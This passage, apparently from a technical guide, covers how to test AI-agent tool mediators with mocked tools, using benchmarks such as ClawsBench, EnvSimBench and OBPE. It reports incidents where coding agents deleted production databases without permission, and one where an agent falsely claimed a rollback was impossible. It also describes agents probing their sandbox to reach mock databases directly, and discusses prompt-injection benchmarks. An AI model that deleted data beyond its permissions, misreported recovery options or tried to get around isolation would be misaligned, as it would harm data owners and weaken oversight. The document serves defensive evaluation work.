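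Abdelwahab says the Railway agent stages every destructive operation for the user to review. However, another predefined tool, `accept-deploy`, commits staged changes and deploys them, so a coding agent could in principle request the removal of a database with one tool and accept it with the other. According to Railway, the safeguard is a label that marks `accept-deploy` as destructive, and clients that respect such labels will ask the user first. The label is only a hint, with the same weaknesses as any tool annotation, and a user who has switched off prompts won't be asked.

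The default setup also leaves the PocketOS route open to any agent that has a shell. It connects the agent to the MCP server through Railway's command-line program, using the developer's own login. According to Railway's documentation, the same program's `railway api` command can run any operation on the public API, so the agent can bypass the predefined tools without even searching for a token. Since April, the 48-hour delay would at least still apply.

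The MCP server that Railway provides for developers' own machines has become less consistent with the claim over time. An early version left out destructive actions by design, according to Railway. The current version includes `remove_volume`, which returns a preview and then requires the argument `confirm: true`. The model can supply that argument itself, so the step may prevent a mistake but doesn't show that a person consented. Railway's documentation also advises customers to limit the MCP server to non-critical environments where possible, which would be unnecessary if agents couldn't misuse it.

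### Replit, and why incidents give no failure rate

Jason Lemkin had a similar experience in July 2025 with the AI agent of Replit, a service for building software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent changed live systems without permission and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A "code and action freeze" was in force at the time, but it was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the production database. Giving the agent a read-only login during the freeze would have enforced it.

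The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost it. After a destructive call, the owner should check the service itself for recovery options, and preferably keep the agent from making further changes in the meantime.

The Replit and PocketOS cases show that such deletions happen with well-known products, but they can't show how often. A failure rate is

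**failures ÷ opportunities to fail**

and public reports supply neither number. Suppose journalists have covered ten deletions. If one deletion in ten becomes public, there were 100, and if one in a thousand does, there were 10,000. Agents might have had one million chances to delete something important, or a hundred million. The rate could then be anything from one in a million to one in a hundred.

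Several records may also describe the same event. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS includes Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), which retells Crane's post. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data. Many other deletions probably never become public. Sutter reports in *Poll* regularly hearing from companies whose agents have unexpectedly deleted production data, but people are more likely to talk about a deletion than about an agent that caused no damage.

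One documented case is enough reason to close the route that led to it. To estimate p, the chance that a call is wrong, the shop also needs to count the runs where nothing went wrong, and it can do that safely only with tools that don't really delete anything.

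## Mocked tools and what makes one adequate

A mocked tool accepts the same calls as a real one and returns plausible results without the real effect. If the shop's agent mistakenly refunds 212 customers through a mocked `issue_refund`, the shop learns of the mistake and no money moves. A model may respond differently to the same request, so the shop needs many runs to estimate how often something goes wrong.

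*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the communications company Dialpad tested language models on customer-support work. Dialpad's live tools limit how often anyone can call them, a test could alter real customer data, and many of the tools have no separate test environment. The researchers therefore mocked 281 of the tools.

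A mocked tool is adequate for a test if it meets three conditions:

- **The same interface.** The mock has the real tool's name, schema and message format, so the agent and the mediator run unchanged. Suppose the mock takes amounts in cents and the real tool takes euros. A mediator with a limit of 20,000 would stop every refund above 200 euros in the test, but would let through refunds of up to 20,000 euros afterwards.
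- **Enough fidelity for the question.** To find out whether the mediator holds the third refund of 190 euros, the shop needs only a tool that replies "refunded". To find out whether a dropped connection leads to a double payment, it needs a mock that drops connections and remembers idempotency keys. A test of the tracker attack needs a database that counts correctly, which isn't a given, since Millstone and colleagues' mocks for OBPE had a faulty query evaluator.
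- **No route to a real effect.** Nothing the agent does during the test can reach a real customer, payment or website, whether it uses the mock or goes around it.

### Five kinds of mocked tool

| Kind | What happens when the agent calls `issue_refund` | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | the mock always returns "refunded" | later lookups don't show the refund |
| Stateful mock | the mock updates a copy of the order table | it behaves only as its developer expected |
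| Imitation by a language model | a model writes a plausible reply | the reply may not match any consistent state |
| Real software in an isolated container | the shop's own refund code runs on invented orders | it takes work to set up and still needs a stand-in for the payment provider |
| Provider's test environment | the payment provider processes a pretend refund | the provider decides what to simulate, and a live key would move real money |

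A container is a package that runs software separately from the rest of the machine.

Fixed responses are fine for testing a mediator's decision on a single call, but they can cause mistakes that the real tool wouldn't. Suppose the agent refunds order A-1042 and then looks it up to check that the refund went through. With fixed responses, the order still appears unrefunded, so the agent may sensibly issue the refund again. The log then shows a double refund that the agent probably wouldn't have made in the real shop.

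A test can combine several kinds. The shop could run its own refund code in a container and connect it to the payment provider's test environment, which would return the provider's actual error messages.

### Mocks of the shop's three tools

A stateful mock for the shop takes about 40 lines of Python:

```python
import copy

class MockShop:
    def __init__(self, snapshot):
        self.state = copy.deepcopy(snapshot)
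        self.attempts = []
        self.drop_next_reply = False

    def query_orders(self, order_id=None, customer_email=None, limit=500):
        self.attempts.append(("query_orders", order_id, customer_email, limit))
        rows = [o for o in self.state["orders"].values()
                if order_id in (None, o["order_id"])
                and customer_email in (None, o["email"])]
        return copy.deepcopy(rows[:limit])

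    def issue_refund(self, order_id, cents, key):
        self.attempts.append(("issue_refund", order_id, cents, key))
        if key not in self.state["refunds"]:
            order = self.state["orders"].get(order_id)
            if order is None or not 0 < cents <= order["paid"] - order["refunded"]:
                return "error: refund not possible"
            order["refunded"] += cents
            self.state["refunds"][key] = (order_id, cents)
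        if self.drop_next_reply:
            self.drop_next_reply = False
            raise ConnectionError
        return "refunded"

    def deploy_release(self, version, target):
        self.attempts.append(("deploy_release", version, target))
        release = self.state["releases"].get(version)
        if release is None:
            return "error: unknown version"
        self.state["sites"][target] = version
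        if target == "live":
            self.state["prices"].update(release["prices"])
            self.state["outbox"] += release["emails"]
        return f"{version} deployed to {target}"
```

A thin server around this class would offer the three tools over the Model Context Protocol with their usual schemas. The mediator adds the idempotency key, as it does for the real payment provider.

Every method records the call before doing anything else, so the list of attempts includes calls that fail. For example, if the agent tries to refund an order that doesn't exist, the mock records the attempt but its state doesn't change. A call that the mediator refuses never reaches the mock and appears only in the mediator's log. The shop needs both records to tell a well-behaved agent from a badly behaved one that the mediator stopped.

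Setting `drop_next_reply` makes the mock record the refund and then break the connection. The final state shows whether a retry refunded the customer twice.

The `deploy_release` mock is the weakest of the three. It changes the prices and adds unsent emails to an outbox, but only if a developer has listed those effects in the snapshot. Nobody would have listed the coffee machine's 4-euro price, because it was a typing error. To catch that error, the shop has to run the real version 2.4 in a container and read the prices from the resulting website.

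### ClawsBench's recordings from real accounts

A developer who misunderstands a real tool will build the same misunderstanding into the mock. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by checking its mocks against the real services. The benchmark tests agents on office work with mocked versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack, each a separate program with its own small database.

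The researchers sent requests to real accounts and saved 169 request-response pairs. They then compared each mock's responses with these recordings, checking which fields appeared, their types and any side effects. They used this to write 328 automated conformance tests.

The comparison revealed 11 recurring kinds of error, which were fixed before any agents were tested. In the most common kind, a mock returned a complete object after a change, while the real service returned only a few fields. This can invalidate a test of mediation. If the shop's mocked `issue_refund` returned the whole order, including the customer's email address, the test would report a leak that the real tool doesn't have.

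The mocks still have gaps: the Slack mock implements 45 of 83 methods and the Gmail mock 62 of 67. None of them imitates rate limits, delays or simultaneous access, so a test on similar mocks would miss the case where two refunds arrive together and both pass the refund limit check. Recordings also go out of date when a service changes. Li, Choe and colleagues made or refreshed theirs within two weeks of the experiments, but a shop that reuses its mocks for a year would have to repeat the comparison.

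It isn't clear how much this work improved the results. The researchers acknowledge that they can't confirm that simpler mocks would have produced different scores.

### Scoring by comparing states

ClawsBench saves each database before a task and compares it with the database afterwards. The score depends on what changed, so the same final state always gets the same score, regardless of which commands the agent used or what it claimed to have done.

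The shop could do this with sets. If E is the set of changes the task called for and A is the set of changes the agent made, then

**missing = E − A** and **excess = A − E**

For the chipped mugs, E contains 30 refunds and A contains 212, with none missing and 182 excess. A test that only checked whether every customer with a chipped mug got a refund would have passed.

Of ClawsBench's 44 tasks, 20 are ordinary and score from 0 to 1. The other 24 contain a trap, such as a confidential file in a folder the agent has to share, and score from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing gets 0, and one that causes irreversible harm gets a negative score. ClawsBench counts any negative score as an unsafe action.

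Comparing states can't detect a harmful read. If an agent fetches 500 customer records and puts them in its answer to a staff member, the order table is the same afterwards. The shop has to look for such a read in the list of attempts and the agent's output.

### Unsafe actions on ClawsBench

Li, Choe and colleagues ran 7,224 trials with six models and four harnesses. In some trials the agents got two kinds of help: files explaining how to use each service, and a page of ten general rules, five of them about safety. With both, agents completed 39–64% of ordinary tasks and took an unsafe action in 7–33% of trials on the tasks with traps. These are the results with both kinds of help on OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from any provider:

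| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Unsafe actions | Trap tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

The ranking is uncertain because there are only 24 trap tasks. The 95% interval for the rate of unsafe actions is 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4 and 8% to 40% for Claude Opus 4.6. All six models are also older than today's best.

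Without any help, the same models on OpenClaw took unsafe actions in 0–4% of trials, but they completed only 0–8% of the ordinary tasks. An agent that can't find the command for sending an email, for example, can't send one to the wrong person. The last column of the table is therefore essential for telling careful agents from agents that are stuck. Similarly, if a shop tested its mediator with an agent too weak to issue refunds, the test would find no faults in how the mediator handles them, even if there were some.

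In one of the traps, the agent has to update contracts, but a legal review document says not to amend them until the client has been notified. GLM-5 on OpenClaw amended them in 67% of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OpenClaw never did. In the Claude Code harness, however, Sonnet noticed the restriction but changed all five contracts anyway. One of the safety rules told it to ignore instructions embedded in documents, and it treated the legal review as one of those instructions.

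The mocks also influenced the results. Their responses included a warning that authentication was disabled, and GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw stopped because of it in 39 runs. In the Codex harness, the same model got the same warning and carried on. Its low rate of unsafe actions on OpenClaw therefore partly reflects these refusals. A mock should leave out any message that the real service wouldn't send. Agents may also change their behaviour because they recognise a test.

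The researchers designed the 24 tasks to provoke harm, so the rates of 7–33% don't estimate how often an office agent does harm in ordinary use. The shop can't use them as p, the chance that a call is wrong, but it can compare two versions of its mediator by running both on the same set of such tasks.

### Why an allowlist of commands can admit harm

In these tests, OpenClaw refused shell commands by default and allowed only six programs, unless someone approved an exception, which expired after 30 minutes. Even with these restrictions, agents given both the general rules and the files about each service took unsafe actions in up to 23% of trials on the tasks with traps. GLM-5 did so in 29% when it had the files but not the rules.

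An allowlist of commands restricts which programs an agent may run, but much of the harm depends on what it asks them to do. The agents worked by calling each service from the shell. A program that can email meeting notes to a colleague can also email salaries to a stranger, and an allowlist that checks only the program's name will permit both. Suppose the shop's agent could run just one command, called `shop`:

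```
shop refund A-1042 12
shop refund A-1042 400
```

Both lines pass the allowlist, though the first refunds a mug and the second may be a costly mistake.

Allowlists are still useful. One that excludes language interpreters stops an agent from running arbitrary programs, which no limit on refunds could do. But the shop needs rules about arguments and running totals as well.

ClawsBench doesn't show how much OpenClaw's allowlist helped. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an unsafe rate of 23% on OpenClaw and 33% on Gemini CLI, Google's harness. Li, Choe and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemini CLI's safety checker, which allows a command if the checker isn't working. However, the harnesses differ in many ways, and nobody ran OpenClaw without its allowlist. With full help, Claude Code and Codex had unsafe rates within three percentage points of OpenClaw's for the same models.

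### Tools imitated by a language model

Building five mocks and 328 tests is a lot of work, so some researchers use a language model to simulate the tool. The model receives the agent's call and a description of the tool, and writes what the tool might have returned.

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early test of agent safety built this way. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), it used OpenAI's GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools across 144 test cases. A case took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours to build a real test environment. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found to be real risks and the rest to be false alarms.

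Imitation has a more basic problem with calls that change something. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven recent models the current state of a simulated system, a tool call and the program code of the tool. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the state. The researchers then ran the code and compared. The ranges below cover the seven models:

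| Changes the call should make | Calls tested | Exact reply | Correct final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 66–84% | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 10–96% | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 12.5–81.5% | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 8–74% | 4–28% |

The models almost always got the state right for calls that change nothing, but did so only 10–23% of the time across all calls that change something. Most models score slightly better in the last row than in the one above it, because many of the largest updates repeat one simple change. The very low scores for replies come mostly from two models that left out the expected formatting.

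When a model imitating a tool gets the state wrong, its reply is often still correct. Among calls that should have made at least three changes, four of the seven models gave exactly the right reply in 50–64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. For example, an imitated `issue_refund` might return "refunded" without increasing the refunded amount on the order. The agent then has no sign that anything is wrong, and the final comparison of states finds no refund.

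The test is somewhat harsh on the models. They answered without extended reasoning, and a single wrong field makes the whole state wrong. Some fields hold the time the code ran, which a model can't know. Even so, the experiment shows that the shop should run the tool's code if it has it.

The imitated tools in *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did much better, giving the right response to 151 of 161 calls (94%) when compared with the programmed tools of an existing benchmark. Most of the errors came from checking things in a different order, such as checking the user's login before the arguments. The results don't really conflict, because SynthTools compared responses, and the models in EnvSimBench also did fairly well on those apart from formatting. The worst results in EnvSimBench concern the complete state after a change. SynthTools also used ordinary code to check that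 each call had the required arguments, and left the rest to the model.

Scoring is also less certain when a language model imitates the tools. Laskar and colleagues used one to generate the replies of Dialpad's mocked tools. GPT-5.4 passed 90.6% of scenarios when a simple program checked only whether the agent had called the required tools and finished the conversation. When five language models judged the same conversations more fully, its pass rate ranged from 33.8% to 58.6%, depending on the judge. ClawsBench avoids such disagreements by reading the result from a database.

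### Mocks that a model writes as code

A language model can also write a mock once, as an ordinary program, instead of simulating the tool during every test. The mock then responds the same way whenever it receives the same call in the same state, and a developer can read and correct its code.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, built mocks of workplace and social-media tools. They made valid calls to real test accounts and then deliberately invalid ones, such as calls with a missing field or an impossible combination of values. They gave the recorded calls and responses to a language model, which wrote a program that behaved like the tool.

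They checked this on 14 tools from Lark, a workplace application, using 25 real calls that had succeeded and 25 that had failed. They first gave each mock the same data that the real tool had held at the time:

| Source for the mock | Valid calls accepted | Invalid calls rejected | Agreement with the real tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| recorded calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

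Documentation tends to leave out some restrictions and the exact form of errors, so a mock written from it rejects valid calls and accepts invalid ones. A mediator test on such a mock would be hard to interpret, because the mock itself would block about half of the valid calls.

With only 50 calls, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The figure also describes single calls, while an agent's task may need many. If a mock handles each call correctly with probability q, and errors are independent, the chance that it gets through n calls without an error is

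**qⁿ**

If the mock gets each call right with probability q = 0.94 and errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 calls in a task right is about 29%. In practice the errors probably cluster in a few tools or situations, so some tasks would run perfectly and others would fail every time. The shop should look at which calls a mock gets wrong as well as how many. A mock that always mishandles refunds is useless for testing a refund limit, even if it gets 94% of all calls right.

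The shop can write the mocks for its three tools by hand and check them against a few dozen recorded calls. If it had Dialpad's 281 tools, it would save a lot of time by having a model write the code from recordings. Live imitation seems best suited to lookups, where the state doesn't change and an occasional odd reply does little harm.

### Do more realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour?

If a more realistic environment brings out more unsafe behaviour, a simple mock could make an agent look safer than it is. Li, Fung and colleagues argue that this happens across the field. They compared 40 agent-safety benchmarks published between 2023 and early 2026. By their count, 34 use structured tools in an isolated setting, four use real software in containers, one uses live systems and one uses imitation by a language model.

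Their main example contrasts ToolEmu with OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark that gives agents a real shell, web browser and messaging system inside containers. In ToolEmu, the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. In OpenAgentSafety, agents behaved unsafely in 50–86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to, even when the user's request was harmless.

Differences in the tasks could explain much of this gap. OpenAgentSafety has 356 multi-turn tasks, while ToolEmu has a separate set of 144 cases. The benchmarks also differ in the models tested, the tools available and the method for deciding what counts as unsafe. The comparison is also between the best agent in one benchmark and the full range of agents in the other. False alarms are a less likely explanation because they would tend to raise ToolEmu's rate and make the gap look smaller.

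Li, Fung and colleagues also ran the same 12 models on several benchmarks, two of which test resistance to planted instructions. Every model did worse on AgentDojo, which they class as more realistic, than on InjecAgent. Differences between models can't explain this result, but differences in the tasks and attacks still could. The AgentDojo figures are also hard to believe, because they show attacks succeeding every time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both resisted every attack in InjecAgent. Reading the scale backwards would produce that pattern, so the figures need an independent check. AgentDojo's email and banking tools are also simulated, although the comparison lists AgentDojo among benchmarks that run real tools in containers.

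ClawsBench offers better evidence for one part of the argument. With the same mocks and tasks, unsafe actions rose from almost none once the agents had instructions for using the services. A crude mock that prevents an agent from getting anything done will also hide the harm the agent would do with working tools. But the increase came from what the agents were able to do, so a plain mock that works properly might reveal as much as an elaborate one.

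To measure the effect of realism, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with the same scoring and change only the mock. The shop could do this on a small scale. Suppose it runs 100 tasks on its Python mock and finds 10 unsafe outcomes, then runs the same tasks on its real software in a container and finds 20. Treating the two sets of runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

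**√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.05**

The difference is therefore 10 percentage points, give or take about 10. That would justify more runs but wouldn't settle the question. The shop would probably learn more by looking at the individual tasks that turned unsafe only in the container, since each may point to something the simple mock leaves out.

### Tests that can reach real systems

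A mocked `issue_refund` can't move money, but it doesn't limit what else the agent can reach. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed evaluations that had reached real organisations because of misconfigured test environments. The test machine, its network connection and any credentials the agent can reach matter just as much as the mock.

This is complete mediation again, applied to a test. The PocketOS deletion also began in a staging environment, and a test at the shop could go wrong in similar ways:

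| Assumption | How it could fail | Check before the test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach only the mocks | its shell has an open internet connection | try to reach an outside address from the agent's own account |
| Test credentials open only test systems | someone copied the live payment key into the test settings | ask the provider which account the key belongs to |
| The customers are invented | someone filled the mock with a copy of the live order table | search the test data for a few real customers |
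| Invented addresses belong to nobody | a made-up web or email address turns out to exist | use names reserved for examples, such as example.com |

An instruction to stay inside the test environment enforces none of this. Telling the agent that everything is simulated could even make a misconfiguration more dangerous, because an agent that reached a real database would have been told that deleting it was harmless.

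Isolation also has to withstand agents that try to get around it. In ClawsBench, all six models explored their environment, and some tried to open the mocks' databases directly. After reaching one limit, GPT-5.4 wrote that it was rerunning a command "with escalation". Li, Choe and colleagues had removed the database program from the machine, locked the data files and run the agent under an account with few rights. No agent got past these measures in 7,224 trials. Agents that tried usually then finished the task by permitted means, so the researchers regard the attempts as opportunistic rather than hostile.

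The harness made a large difference here too. GPT-5.4 made 1,471 direct calls to services on its own machine in Codex and 25 in OpenClaw. These measures also protect the scores, because an agent that could edit the database directly could produce the expected final state without using the tools under test.

Cutting off the network completely is awkward because the harness usually has to send requests to the company that runs the model. The shop can solve this by running the harness outside the container and putting only the agent's shell and the mocked tools inside. The harness can then reach the model without giving the agent's commands access to anything beyond the mocks.

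Before each batch of tests, a script running under the agent's account should try to connect to the live database, the payment provider and an outside web address. The batch should start only if all three attempts fail. If the test uses the provider's test environment, that address has to stay open, so the script should instead confirm that no live key is present. Afterwards, someone at the shop should check the real payment account to confirm that the test made no refunds.

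## What tests on mocked tools show about mediation

Suppose the shop has built its mocks, closed the routes to its real systems and run the agent a few hundred times without a bad refund. Before it connects the mediator to the real payment account, it needs answers to three questions, and each calls for a different kind of test:

| Question | Test | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mediator apply its policy? | send it prepared calls and compare its decisions with the written rules | does it hold the third refund of €190? |
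| Does the agent still do useful work? | run an agent on mocked tools, with and without the mediator | do customers with chipped mugs still get their refunds? |
| Would both hold on live systems? | replay real traffic, then run the mediator alongside live work | does the payment provider respond as the mock did? |

A good answer to one question is weak evidence about the others. A mediator that refused every call would get a perfect score on a test made up only of attacks, and an agent could finish all its tasks because the mediator blocked nothing.

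### Testing the mediator with prepared calls

Answering the first question doesn't require a language model. Millstone and colleagues listed 25 obligations for OBPE, such as reapplying the row limit after the database returns its results, and checked them in 352 test cells. They also deliberately introduced faults into the code to see whether the tests would detect them. In the shop's version, such a fault might combine limits of 100 and 20 into 100 instead of 20. The tests detected all 23 faults that changed the mediator's behaviour.

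A mediator made of ordinary code can also check a log of past tool calls. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that a checker of this kind made the same decision on each of 2,975 recorded tool calls whether it ran afterwards or in simulated live use. The shop could therefore try a new refund limit on last month's log. But the log is a poor guide after the first new refusal, because the agent would then have acted differently.

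A test of mediation has to score the tool calls that actually ran. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls, and its tests used the AgentDojo benchmark. With one Llama model in the simulated Slack workspace, AgentDojo counted 10.5% of attacks as successful, although no malicious call had got past the check. Its success flag counts some attacks whose goals need only text, and some calls that the agent attempted but that never ran. The flag also missed attacks in the simulated bank, where it showed no successes even though planted instructions had diverted some payments to other known payees.

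### What 48 blocked attacks can establish

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a mediator that searches the text in a tool call's arguments for 22 suspicious patterns and then applies written policies. In tests, it blocked all 48 prepared attacks, which covered seven categories, such as database commands hidden in an input and attempts to read password files. It also wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

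If a mediator blocks each attack with probability b, independently of the others, the chance that it blocks all 48 is b⁴⁸. For b = 0.95 that is about 8.5%, so a mediator that misses one attack in twenty would still get a perfect score about one time in twelve. The usual 95% interval keeps every value of b that would produce the perfect score at least 2.5% of the time:

**b⁴⁸ ≥ 0.025, so b ≥ 0.025^(1/48) ≈ 0.926**

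The result is compatible with the mediator missing 7.4% of attacks. The mediator would need to block about 3,700 attacks in a row to rule out a miss rate above 0.1%.

Even the 92.6% depends on the 48 attacks being a random sample of those the mediator will face. Yuan and colleagues took them from known techniques, which the 22 patterns are also meant to detect, and they acknowledge that new variants may get through. Real attackers reuse the attacks that succeed. The 48 attacks also aren't independent, since eleven are database injections and a single pattern may catch several.

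All six false alarms were ordinary database queries containing the word OR. If the shop's staff often ask for orders that are "late or unpaid", the agent will write many such queries and the false alarm rate will exceed 1.2%.

A rate per call also looks smaller than the disruption it causes. If false alarms occur at random with probability r, the chance of at least one in n calls is

**1 − (1 − r)ⁿ**

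If a mediator wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one call in about 30% of harmless 29-call runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that catch most attacks but raise false alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. On tasks of about 29 calls, the two mediators could therefore be equally annoying, even though the 1.2% is measured per call and the 29.3% per run.

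A false-rejection rate of zero may reflect an easy test. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports no false rejections in 1,000 simulated trials. It attributes this to the simulation's clear line between authorized and unauthorized actions, and says some false rejections should be expected in real use.

### OBPE's experiment with four models

Measuring useful work requires putting an agent behind the mediator. Millstone and colleagues did this with 71 tasks on mocked versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, each with a minimal prompt, with six added rules about handling data, and with the same rules plus OBPE. They also tested Sonnet in five other configurations, making 17 combinations of model and configuration. They ran every task three times in each combination, for a total of 3,621 trials, and started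 each trial with a fresh copy of the records.

The main security measure came from the logs. A trial failed if protected data entered the model's context, if an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent had done the requested job. A trial counted as safe and useful if it had no security failure, the agent had finished and tried the expected tools, and the judge found that it had done the allowed work without disclosing a protected fact. Across the four models:

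| Outcome | Minimal prompt | Six rules | Six rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

These percentages give every trial equal weight, although many tasks are variations on one scenario. The 71 tasks fall into 35 groups, of which 23 contain one task and the largest contains 12. For their main analysis, Millstone and colleagues compared each task with and without OBPE, averaged the differences within each group, and then weighted the groups equally. By this measure, OBPE reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% interval 27.7 to 54.9), compared with a raw difference of 57.4 points.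 Safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2), or by 19.1 points (6.9 to 32.2) with GPT-5 as the judge.

The smaller figures are probably a better guide to scenarios outside the test, because the largest group doesn't dominate them. OBPE reduced failures on all four models, by 32.4 to 49.3 points. It did better in 23 of the 34 groups that contributed to the comparison and tied in the other 11.

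The fall in fulfilled tasks mixes two effects. The policy was supposed to refuse ten tasks and hold two, and the judge counted all twelve as unfulfilled. It was supposed to let five tasks through unchanged, where agents fulfilled 90.0%, and to narrow or edit the other 54, where they fulfilled 71.7%:

**(5 × 90.0% + 54 × 71.7% + 12 × 0%) / 71 ≈ 60.9%**

So a perfect agent could have fulfilled only 59 of the 71 tasks (83.1%). The policy working as intended explains part of the drop from 79.1%, and its interference with other work may explain the rest.

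The size of the benefit depends on whether exposing data to the model counts as a harm. If only exact values in the final answer matter, the rate falls from 3.7% to 0.2%, a much smaller improvement than the headline drop from 57.6% to 0.2%. Counting exposure seems reasonable for an agent with several tools, since any of them might later pass the data on. For an agent that only answers the data's owner, the headline figure overstates what OBPE adds.

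### Why the rules changed answers more than exposure

The six rules cut exact disclosures from 27.5% to 3.7% but barely affected what entered the model's context, because a tool returns its data before the model can decide what to disclose. When the shop's agent looks up A-1042, `query_orders` returns the whole record, including an email address. A rule can keep the address out of the reply, but by then it is already in the model's context.

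A prompt can affect tool calls because the model writes them, and forbidden changes fell from 8.1% to 5.5%. But an agent can rarely tell which sensitive fields a record contains before reading it, so a rule does little to help it avoid those fields.

OBPE seemed to work without the rules. On Sonnet, it reduced security failures from 59.5% to 1.0% without them and from 61.9% to 0.0% with them. The estimated difference between the two effects was 0.2 points, but the interval, from −12.3 to 12.7, is too wide to rule out that the rules make a difference.

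In another configuration, Millstone and colleagues left Sonnet's tools unprotected and had Claude Haiku 4.5 read each of Sonnet's messages and pass or replace it. Security failures occurred in 58.6% of trials, and 19.7% were safe and useful. In the paired comparison, OBPE's failure rate was 43.4 points lower (27.7 to 59.3) and its rate of safe and useful work was 32.0 points higher (18.8 to 46.0). Reviewing the messages also took 930 extra model calls, and Haiku sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal.

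The result on failures was almost certain in advance, because a reviewer that checks messages acts only after the tool has returned its data or made its change. The result is therefore not evidence against a reviewer that checks each call before it runs, as Claude Code's classifier does.

### Adding protections one at a time

OBPE combines several protections, and Sonnet's remaining configurations show roughly what each contributes. With the six rules alone, 38.1% of its trials had no security failure. Millstone and colleagues then added protections in layers:

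| Protections | No security failure | Task fulfilled | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing calls, narrowing queries, dropping records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| + removing fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| + masking fields and limiting writes | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| + masking patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

The first row shows results close to those of a mediator that can only decide which calls and records to allow. More than half the trials in that row had a failure, mostly because a permitted record can contain a forbidden field. This is a good reason for the shop to write an output schema for `query_orders` early.

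In the paired analysis, the three later layers reduced the failure rate by a further 9.9, 7.8 and 11.5 percentage points. All three intervals exclude zero, though the middle one barely does (0.3 to 16.7). The middle layer contains two protections, and the test can't separate their effects. The layers were always added in the same order, and their measured effects might differ in another order. The 100.0% in the last row applies only to the text in these mocks.

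In the 20 adversarial tasks, out of 71 in total, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker that could rephrase its request after every reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a security failure in 173 of 231 completed runs (74.9%) against agents with only the rules, and in 2 of 227 (0.9%) against agents with OBPE. In both OBPE failures, the agent worked out an email address from information it was allowed to have, as in the cases described earlier.

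The attacker knew nothing about OBPE's policy and, unlike a determined intruder, didn't probe the connectors for gaps. A bug in the test loop also left 22 adversarial runs unfinished, 13 of them with OBPE.

### How much weight the result can bear

Millstone and colleagues were Redpanda employees and had a commercial interest in the outcome. They fixed the tasks, scoring code and exclusions before the main run, which left less room for favourable choices, although they still chose the tasks and wrote the policies. They released the transcripts so that others can recalculate the results.

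That choice matters most for usefulness. In 66 of the 71 tasks, the policy was supposed to intervene, whereas most of the shop's everyday lookups would need little intervention. The other five tasks, which should have passed unchanged, were each run twelve times with OBPE across the four models, for 60 trials in total. Those trials can't establish how often OBPE would obstruct harmless work, especially since repeating one task twelve times is less informative than running twelve different tasks once.

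The usefulness scores also depend on language models, and no person checked them. The two judges agreed on whether the agent had fulfilled the task in 87.2% of trials. Both found a large gain, so a quirk of one judge can't explain it, but they could share a bias. The security measure is more reliable because it comes from the logs. Some outcomes were missing there too, and Millstone and colleagues recalculated the estimate of 41.2 points to account for them. It fell to 33.8 when every missing outcome was counted against OBPE and rose to 43.1 when every one was counted in its favour.

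The fault in the mocks is more worrying. To narrow a lookup, OBPE combines the agent's filter with the policy's. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the mock's query evaluator couldn't handle the combined query and fell back to something simpler. In 65 of those trials, the fallback widened the filter, as if the shop had asked for one customer's orders from the last 90 days and received older ones too. In the other 51, it lost the sort order, which can change which records appear on a page with a row limit.

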